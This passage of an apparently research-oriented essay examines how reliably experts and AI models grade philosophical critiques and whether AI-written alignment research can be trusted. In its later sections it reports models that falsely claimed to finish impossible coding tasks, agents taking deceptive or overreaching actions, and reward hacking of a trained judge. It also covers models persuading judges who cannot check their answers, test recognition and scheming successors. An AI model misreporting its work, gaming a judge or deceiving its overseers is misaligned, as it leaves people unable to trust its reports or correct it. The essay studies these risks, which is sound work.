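This comparison favours the human raters, because their own scores are part of the average and GPT-5's are not. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated. Oesterheld's ratings were still closer to Cooper's first ratings than GPT-5's were, with average differences of 0.139 and 0.208 respectively.

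Much of the early disagreement may have come from carelessness. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper rechecked most of her own, which cut the distance between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult language models' ratings as she did this, but thought they helped much less than checking again. Raters had also misjudged at a glance what share of a critique was correct, and these mistakes were usually easy to fix.

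Large disagreements arose most often because raters interpreted the position or the critique differently. In another part of the dataset, they debated which claim was the main conclusion of a blog post that Oesterheld himself had written. A critique that refutes one of several points is devastating if that point is the main conclusion but minor otherwise.

Raters also had to decide how much background knowledge to use. One position compares selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child with deafening a newborn. One critique of this comparison was, in effect, that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and the embryo would not otherwise have become a hearing child. Many people find that principle attractive, but philosophers know of serious objections to it. The critique seems fairly strong if a rater ignores those objections, and weaker if the rater considers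 them.

Discussion reduced the great majority of large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. That is still a considerable gap on a scale where 0.5 means a critique poses a significant problem. Three disagreements stayed larger, and in one of them the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

In another case, the position was that lack of money does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique used the example of two people, one born without legs and one whose government removed their legs soon after birth. According to the critique, it would be odd to call only the first free to walk. Raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the example.

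The remaining dispute was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have considered this, and gave the critique overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70.

The dispute about freedom is the biggest problem for the thesis. To grade the critique, a rater had to decide whether its example was convincing, and people often disagree about the conclusion because their intuitions about such examples differ. But Cooper and colleagues found that differences in intuition caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation. They also report that, as the thesis predicts, raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about whether its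 conclusion was correct, but this is only one case.

### Could the raters agree and be wrong?

The four main raters co-wrote the paper and share an interest in decision theory and AI safety. They may have learned the same standards from the same literature, which could lead them all to overrate the same kind of argument. In Goldman's terms, their agreement is strong evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree on a wrong rating than on a right one. Discussion makes this harder to establish, because ratings converge whether one rater corrects another's oversight or passes on a mistake.

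Detailed rules can also lead raters to agree without giving them insight. Under one such rule, when a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible interpretation on which the critique does worst. This makes their ratings more consistent, whether or not it is the best way to treat ambiguity.

The Aunt Dahlia critique, which received three scores of 0.95 or more, may be less conclusive than those scores suggest. Premise 2 implies that someone ought to do something only when combined with facts about what Aunt Dahlia believes. If she had no moral beliefs, it would have no moral consequences. Philosophers have long argued about how to classify such mixed claims, so a specialist might call the critique promising but incomplete.

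Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. A good test would be to give the same critiques and rules to philosophers from rival schools who had never worked together. The investigators could also plant an invalid inference in some critiques, so that part of the test had a known answer. Close agreement among the philosophers, including on the planted errors, would be much better evidence for the thesis than agreement among colleagues.

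### Models that overrated nonsense

Graded arguments would be most useful if AI models could do the grading, because an expert needs 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short critique carefully. Early language models gave lenient ratings to much simpler material. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, had several models rate the profundity of Pennycook's pseudo-profound sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' average rating was 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people.

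The models still ranked motivational quotations highest, nonsense second and mundane statements lowest, as people had. GPT-4 overrated all three types by similar amounts, so it was mostly too lenient in general. Most of the other models overrated the nonsense in particular. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step did not help, but showing it one or three rated examples lowered its ratings of the nonsense to about the human level and left its other ratings unchanged.

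A version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF gave higher ratings than the version trained without it. This suggests that training on approval made the model give high ratings more readily, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

Thomas's student project, *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs*, examined how a small Llama 3 model represented 600 statements. The representations differed mainly by how abstract the statements were, and profound quotations and nonsense were about equally abstract. A simple classifier still sorted the representations into profound, pseudo-profound and mundane with 98% accuracy. But Thomas had generated all the nonsense from 130 sentence templates, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the templates.

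### Experts and a model judge counterexamples

More recent models can follow a philosophical argument, but they may still accept too much. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested this in *The Counterexample Game*, using a standard philosophical exercise. One philosopher proposes a definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun", and another looks for a case it gets wrong. The first then repairs the definition, and they repeat the process.

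Drucker, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, had Claude Opus 4.5 play both roles for 20 concepts. They and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of its counterexamples without knowing which round each came from. The five judges accepted 32% on average, while another copy of Opus accepted 60%.

Some cases were easy. Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the definition of a game, because poker is still a game when a player isn't having fun. Everyone rejected the case of a rural family whose nearest neighbour lived two miles away as a counterexample to the idea that neighbours live close together, because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

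Opus also accepted children's make-believe without fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of "game", but four of the five people did not think it was a game. Opus cited how developmental psychologists and game theorists use the word. LMCA's raters would give no credit for that appeal, and game theorists use the word in a technical sense.

Comparing Opus's verdict on each counterexample with each person's gives 300 pairs of verdicts:

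| | Opus accepts | Opus rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Person rejects | 96 | 108 | 204 |

If the people were right, Opus accepted 88% of the good counterexamples and 47% of the bad ones. It could tell good from bad to some extent, but its acceptance reduced the odds that a counterexample was bad by only a little under half. People had rejected more than half of the counterexamples it accepted.

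But the people's verdicts were not a reliable standard. Any two people gave the same verdict between 57% and 78% of the time, with kappa from 0.10 to 0.38. Kappa between Opus and individual people ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, so Opus agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. One definition of accusing involved saying that someone did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling a child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample, one thought the definition already covered it, and one found the definition ambiguous.

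This low agreement among people with similar training suggests that LMCA's raters may have benefited from detailed rules, long discussions and many plainly bad critiques. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Drucker and Mahowald asked for quick verdicts on definitions that are often meant to be subtle. Opus was also judging counterexamples written by a copy of itself, so the study cannot show whether it would have been as lenient with a human philosopher's.

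Drucker and Mahowald also let three other models take turns attacking and repairing definitions for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus judged that the definitions became slightly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. The models kept raising objections even when few were valid, and the repairs mostly added exceptions. A developer who automated such a loop with a lenient judge could mistake a longer definition for a better one.

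### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues combined an enlarged version of LMCA with two other tests. They hope that measuring conceptual reasoning will help developers improve it, so that models can contribute more to work on AI risk. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (2026), williawa objects that current models are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

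| Part of the index | Weight | What it tests | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Agreement with experts' ratings of arguments | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Consistency of a model's beliefs and preferences | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Decision puzzles with correct answers | About 100 |

The enlarged LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because human ratings are noisy. The maximum for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91.

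On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, plus or minus 2.1 points. To reach that total, it would have needed at least about 56 on LMCA, even with perfect scores on the other two parts. Claude Fable 5 did better than other Anthropic models on many outside benchmarks but not on this index. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Stronger models have appeared since August. The evaluator METR included LMCA in its preliminary tests of one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

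#### Puzzles with an answer key

DTBench covers decisions where someone can predict what the decision-maker will do, or where the decision-maker interacts with copies of itself. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it has predicted that the player will take that box alone and leave a second box holding a smaller prize. Philosophers disagree about whether the player should take one box or both.

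The index leaves out 130 questions about such disputes and uses 407 that have correct answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds. One disputed question is whether someone playing against an exact copy of themselves should cooperate, which depends on which decision theory a person accepts. One question with a correct answer is whether a player facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should first buy a sleep mask, which can be worked out from the details of the puzzle.

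Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, compared with the 40% that Epoch AI gives as the score from random guessing. This shows that a model can reason well about an abstract philosophical subject when the assumptions determine the answer, but not that it can judge which assumptions are right.

#### What an LMCA score leaves out

The LMCA score is a correlation, so it measures only how well a model tells better critiques from worse ones. Adding 0.3 to every rating would leave the score unchanged, but a user who relied on those inflated ratings would take many mediocre objections seriously. Leniency was a problem in 2025, and on a measure that penalizes it, only a few of the leading models did better than a judge that gave every critique the average score.

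The score also cannot show that a model judges arguments better than the experts do. A model that identified a flaw the experts had missed would score lower than one that missed it too. This matters more as models approach the ceiling, which Cooper and colleagues loosely expect to begin on LMCA in about August 2027.

Experts can partly deal with this by rechecking cases where a good model disagrees with them, as Cooper did for her largest disagreements with the best models in the 2025 version. This improves the ratings if the model has found a real flaw, but moves them towards the model's mistakes if it is merely persuasive. Agreement between expert and model rises in both cases.

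One person, Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Most of the second opinions came from her colleagues, so the estimated ceiling reflects how well that group agrees, not how well philosophers in general would.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

Developers could use these ratings to train models as well as test them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers had an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. They took the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They then trained the model to match the expert ratings and tested it on critiques left out of the training data.

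Training helped in all five trials, each using a different split of the data. It closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much better judge. Qwen improved most on bad critiques. The table covers the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower in one test set.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before | Scored 0.9 or more after |
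|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The researchers mainly measured how often the judge ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with larger penalties when the expert had rated them further apart. In one trial this error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and with longer training it fell to 0.053. A judge that had only become stricter would also have stopped giving high scores to bad critiques, but it would not have improved on this measure.

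The gap between 29% and 10% may make Qwen look more biased towards AI prose than it was. To find difficult examples for LMCA, Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques and other models rate them. They then chose mainly critiques on which the best model judges disagreed, plus some that those judges rated highly. The worthless critiques in the dataset were therefore more likely than ordinary worthless critiques to get high ratings from a model. The researchers consider this selection effect fairly weak, since they didn't choose critiques specifically to get high ratings from Qwen.

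The judge might also have learned a shortcut. In the 2025 version of LMCA, most model-written critiques were weak, and the long ones that Cooper and colleagues wrote were almost always strong. A judge could do well by guessing who wrote a critique. To test for this, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one. But it did worse than the untrained model on Mandarin translations in two of the five trials. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early. Longer training improved the Mandarin ratings in the one trial where they tried it, but that was not one of the two in which the model had done worse.

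These results make it unlikely that the judge merely memorised the original wording. The researchers acknowledge that it could still rely on shortcuts that rewording doesn't remove, such as the length of a critique or the type of objection in it.

The researchers hope that other models could learn to write better arguments by training against such a judge, but they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Training for high scores also rewards arguments that exploit weaknesses in the judge, and finding no weaknesses in a small test is only limited evidence that none exist. If 5% of worthless model-written critiques scored 0.9 or more, a test of 58 of them would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding no such scores. At that rate, if a developer generated 1,000 worthless critiques, about 50 would fool the judge, and selecting for high scores would pick them out. To find out whether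 training had improved the arguments or only the scores, the developer would need experts to rate the new arguments without seeing those scores.

### What consistency can reveal

ACCoRD, the remaining part of the index, tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so it requires neither an answer key nor an expert's opinion of the argument. In some tests, one copy of a model estimates the probability of a claim and another copy estimates the probability of a related claim. For example, the probability that humans have free will must be at least as high as the probability that both humans and animals do. Other tests check whether a model's preferences are consistent. Models generated nearly 14,000 of these tests, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved by hand.

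An inconsistency proves that something is wrong. Suppose a model gives the claim about humans a 40% chance and the claim about both humans and animals a 60% chance. At least one number must change, whatever the truth about free will. The two numbers would have to move by at least 20 points in total to become consistent, but the test doesn't show which of them to move. The experiments on philosophers and moral puzzles exposed errors in a similar way.

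Consistency is much weaker evidence that a model is right. A model that gave every claim a 50% chance would pass the test about free will and satisfy the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. It would fail if asked about three rival theories of which exactly one must be true, because its answers would add up to 150%. But a model that was certain of one false theory and of everything that follows from it could pass all these tests.

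In the experiment with Qwen, the model was consistently wrong about some worthless critiques. Even before training, its ratings hardly changed when someone reworded a critique, yet it gave 29% of the worthless model-written critiques in the test set a score of at least 0.9. If developers reward consistency in training, a model could learn to make its mistakes agree with each other, which would leave fewer contradictions for anyone to find.

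Checking an argument's logic has the same limit. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that uses several AI tasks to answer philosophical questions. It records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and it uses Lean to check arguments that have a formal version. A critic can then attack a specific claim, and Lean can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow. But Lean would accept a formal version of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, because it is valid. A person would still have to decide whether her beliefs are all true, and whether saying so is already a moral claim.

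## Can AI be trusted with safety research that people cannot check?

A model that accepts a bad argument about free will does little harm. Accepting bad arguments matters much more in *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, because a leading proposal is to have AI models do a growing share of this research on their own successors. Carlsmith argues that developers might need this help because, if AI speeds up work on making models more capable while safety work still depends on a small number of human researchers, the humans will probably run out of time.

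Some alignment research is conceptual. Researchers have to decide which dangers future models might pose, what it means for a model to have a goal, and whether reassuring test results justify releasing a model. Carlsmith points out that developers can try again if a training run fails, but they may not get a second chance after releasing a dangerous model they wrongly considered safe.

### Checkable work first

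Carlsmith's intermediate goal is a model that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. To get there, he would first automate the research that experiments can test. For example, one team trained models to write insecure code and found that they became notably misaligned. Another team can repeat the training to check the result. Carlsmith compares such work to biology or physics, with the advantage that experiments on models run at the speed of a computer.

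Large numbers of AI researchers could then run experiments to improve methods for judging conceptual work. A developer might keep some recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using debate or another method of scalable oversight. If they succeeded, the method would have let them supervise research they could not assess alone. For forecasting, Carlsmith suggests simulating a simple society, having a model predict its future, and then running the simulation forward to check the prediction.

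He also wants evidence about the model that produced the work. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because few suspects could invent one, but the same alibi is weaker evidence from a superintelligent suspect who could. To learn how far to trust a model, researchers could train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that people can still mark, and use the results to predict its performance on problems nobody can mark. This assumes that nothing important changes when people can no longer mark the answers. In the experiments on training for human approval, some models learned to persuade judges who could not check their answers, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

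Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an expert-level AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that arguing that it is safe will be partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

### What does an experiment measure?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement too. He had wanted to know how long the body takes to reabsorb the chemicals that nerve cells release as signals. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would not have settled the disagreement, because each would have given the same number again. Wentworth thinks the experimenters who got the shorter figure timed how quickly the chemical cleared the gap between two cells and assumed that it had been reabsorbed,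 when most of it had diffused away.

A model that runs experiments without good conceptual judgement could produce many repeatable results and misinterpret them. In alignment research, for example, the model it is studying might score well on an honesty test because it recognised the test, and every repetition would give the same score.

Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Once somebody suggests that the chemical diffuses away, experimenters can probably test the idea. Wentworth made the strongest point in the exchange when he answered that a person can usually check a model's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Language models had already failed to mention a conceptual confusion in work he showed them. Stephen Hsu had a similar experience when several models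 approved a physics paper whose central condition addressed the wrong question.

Carlsmith countered that companies face the same difficulty in automating biology and in making models more capable, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Wentworth largely agreed about the incentive but doubted that heavy reinforcement learning would be the solution. The incentive also helps only if the solution arrives in time, and Carlsmith warned that companies may automate the work of making models more capable long before they turn to biology.

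Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks Carlsmith's categories distract from the simpler question of how easily people can verify progress. In Byrnes's account, a few perceptive scientists often work out the answer early from indirect hints, then collect evidence until even colleagues with poor judgement have to accept it. Supporters of plate tectonics could keep gathering independent evidence this way. Bad ideas survive in philosophy because philosophers can't do the same, and the people who hold those ideas can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves.

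That contrast is slightly overstated, since most specialists did give up the theory of knowledge that Edmund Gettier attacked. But it is still a reason to worry about the people in Carlsmith's plan as well as the models, because an institution that cannot identify its best conceptual researchers will not know whose judgement to train a model on.

### Ability and disposition

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, separates a model's ability to do good philosophy from its disposition to do it. He uses "good philosophy" to mean extending human concepts to new situations in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He expects that advanced models will eventually be able to do this, because they will understand very well how people reason. But a model that can predict what people would endorse may still not act on that prediction.

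His main example is manipulation. A superintelligent adviser might know that a person will choose A if it describes the options one way and B if it describes them another way. Asking the person which description is manipulative won't settle the question, because the way the adviser asks will also influence the answer. The adviser has to judge for itself what counts as manipulation, in a situation with no close human precedent.

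Carlsmith suspects that developers will find it harder to evaluate philosophy than other conceptual work. People can eventually score a forecast, and developers can test their methods of arguing for safety on models that could do little harm. Ethics never provides such feedback. There may also be no objectively correct way to extend some moral concepts. If so, a model would have to learn a specifically human way of extending them, and general reasoning skill might not be enough for that.

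He does not think developers must solve philosophy first. A model does not need a subtle theory to recognise that killing people is unacceptable, and questions about governing space can wait until better models can help with them. Manipulation is more urgent, because alignment researchers will rely on models that are already able to manipulate them.

The distinction also limits what a test of philosophical skill can establish. A model with a high score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index can judge arguments under test conditions, but it might still flatter a user who presents a bad argument. Liang and colleagues found a comparable gap in their shopping experiment, where training for user satisfaction made a model's claims less faithful to its own probability estimates.

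### Misleading research without a hidden plan

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research could mislead developers even if no model is *scheming*, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They imagine a chain of models in which human researchers and the current model study its successor and estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming. This estimate is called an *overall safety assessment*. If it is high enough, the successor joins the team and helps assess the next model. Small risks add up over generations. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 18%.

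An assessment can go wrong without any hidden plan, either because individual studies contain errors that nobody notices or because someone combines sound studies badly. Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts, according to company figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. The known cases look more like cheating on a task than pursuing a long-term strategy, and METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

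Humans already write weak safety assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the company's staff survey poor evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. The review is mildly encouraging because outside experts found serious faults by reading the argument, but it cannot show how many faults such readers miss.

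### Are AI errors harder to spot than human ones?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more hidden errors in AI-written research than in comparable human research, even after human review. The best supported reason, backed by experiments from Wen and colleagues and from Zhou, is that training on approval favours the mistakes reviewers overlook. Human researchers also learn to write what referees like, but the effect is probably much stronger in AI models, because a model can go through far more rounds of feedback than a researcher gets in a career. The effect may be weaker when a more capable model can earn approval by being right.

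Models may also make mistakes that no person would make. A model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested, and a human reviewer might not think to look at file names. But the strangeness of such mistakes sometimes makes them easier to notice, and once someone has noticed this one, a simple search will find every other case. The danger is greatest for clues that people cannot see at all. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle features, so even if a test looks realistic to people, its style could reveal that it is a test.

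The amount of research AI could produce is a further concern. If reviewers miss a serious error in one paper out of 50, a team that writes 100 papers will leave two such errors and a system that writes 10,000 will leave 200, even if the reviewers never rush. Additional AI studies might expose some of these errors, and those that affect only their own paper matter little, but errors that other work builds on matter a great deal. Bowkis and colleagues worry especially about models that invent their own measures of safety, because a flaw in a measure would carry over to every later study that tries to improve the score.

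They also expect some solutions for superintelligent systems to rest on arguments that people cannot follow. This is the hardest reason to test now. Carlsmith's plan postpones the problem by aiming for research at the level of top human experts, which other experts should be able to understand. Lean cannot help here the way it does in mathematics, because experts have not agreed on how to state formally that a model is safe.

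The remaining reason is that AI studies may share the same errors, since copies of one model could have written them all. Human researchers share teachers and fashions too, but each has a different brain. Using models from several companies would help only partly, as Zhou's panel of three AI judges showed.

### Ten favourable papers

Shared errors can ruin an assessment even when every paper in it is careful. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the "persona selection" theory, which holds that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

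Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is not. One favourable paper then doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, ten favourable papers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%.

Now add a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would look favourable whatever the model is like. The probability of ten favourable results becomes:

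- if the model is safe, 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.197
- if the model is unsafe, 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.100

The ratio is about 2 to 1. The same reader should now think there is about a 34% chance that the model is unsafe.

| Papers, all favourable | Odds of safety multiplied by, if independent | With a 10% chance that a shared assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.0 |
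| 20 | about 1 million | 1.1 |

After about four favourable papers, each additional one weakens the case that the model is safe. Even a safe model should produce an unfavourable result about one time in five, so a long run without any suggests that the papers would have been favourable whether or not the model was safe. If we start with even odds that the model is safe, ten favourable papers raise the probability of this from 10% to about 67%. A mixed record would be more reassuring. Eight favourable papers and two unfavourable ones multiply the odds of safety by about 28, because the two unfavourable results show that the method can produce them.

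Testing the assumption helps more than adding papers that depend on it. If a separate experiment cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the original ten papers would multiply the odds by about 12. But people can test only the assumptions they know about, and the links between real papers are seldom so simple. Safety engineers sometimes draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which. These can include only the dependencies that people have noticed. Assessors could instead rely on a few key papers chosen by a model, but then they would have to trust the model to pick the papers that matter.

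A recent attempt to measure progress at Anthropic depended heavily on judgement about how to combine evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outside readers therefore cannot repeat the judgement and must decide how far to trust METR, like the novices in Goldman's problem.

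### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

One proposed solution is to train models on tasks that people can check and rely on them to do equally well on tasks that people can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at the similar-looking task of designing new ones. But if the existing tests fail to measure honesty, the model will have learned to predict the wrong thing, and people won't be able to tell from its high scores.

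Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge ordinary writing fairly well, so developers can train models on it directly. Models' skill at writing is therefore weak evidence that abilities carry over from mathematics and code to fuzzier tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

In November 2026, the evaluator METR compared how well models do at coding and at tasks that need judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered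 none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing tests is central to alignment research, so this is more relevant than most benchmark results. It does not show a fixed limit, because METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Both findings can be true if a design can clear that bar without being one METR would use. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

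Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. The difficulty of checking answers may explain only part of this gap, because real work also differs from benchmarks in other ways, such as unclear instructions and missing background.

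A similar ambiguity exists within programming. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's speculation that agents do especially well on one set of coding tasks because the tasks have precise, checkable specifications, because companies train on similar tasks, or both. If agents succeed because they can test their work as they go, they would lose that aid in conceptual research such as philosophy. If they succeed because the tasks resemble their training, then training them on philosophy might help, but developers would need a reliable way to score the answers.

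Weak results today could also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that ability at hard-to-verify tasks may build up unseen and then seem to appear suddenly. If a useful test design requires 20 sound decisions, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will produce a useful design about 1% of the time. At 95%, it will do so about 36% of the time. Developers who saw only the finished designs would see almost no change for a long time, then rapid improvement. It is therefore unwise to assume that models will stay poor at research judgement, but this is no reason to rely on that judgement before the improvement appears.

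### Can better oversight help?

The other proposal is to improve the judging itself, usually by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues caution that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement. An assessor might have to decide how much an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to scheme reveals about a much larger one. Debate has helped judges most when the debaters could supply a fact the judge lacked, but here two debaters could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much the experiment reveals. Splitting up the question is still worthwhile if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but researchers have not yet established this for alignment work.

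The other obstacle is combining the answers. In the original form of debate, a claim follows logically from its parts, so a judge who settles the disputed part also settles the claim. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. Ten debates could each correctly conclude that one of the ten papers favours safety, and an assessor who multiplied the results as if they were independent would still wrongly arrive at odds of 1,024 to 1.

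To reduce this problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having a model replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second model would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its accuracy would be the new studies' score. People could then examine a handful of papers closely. But new studies that reproduced a shared mistake from the originals would also score well, so this method would make the mistake easier to look for without removing it.

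They also propose a contest in which one team has a model hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Because the first team knows where the errors are, the contest would measure how often reviewers miss them and which review methods work best. It would cover only the kinds of error that the first team or its model came up with, so it would not test whether reviewers catch a mistaken assumption that both teams and their models share.
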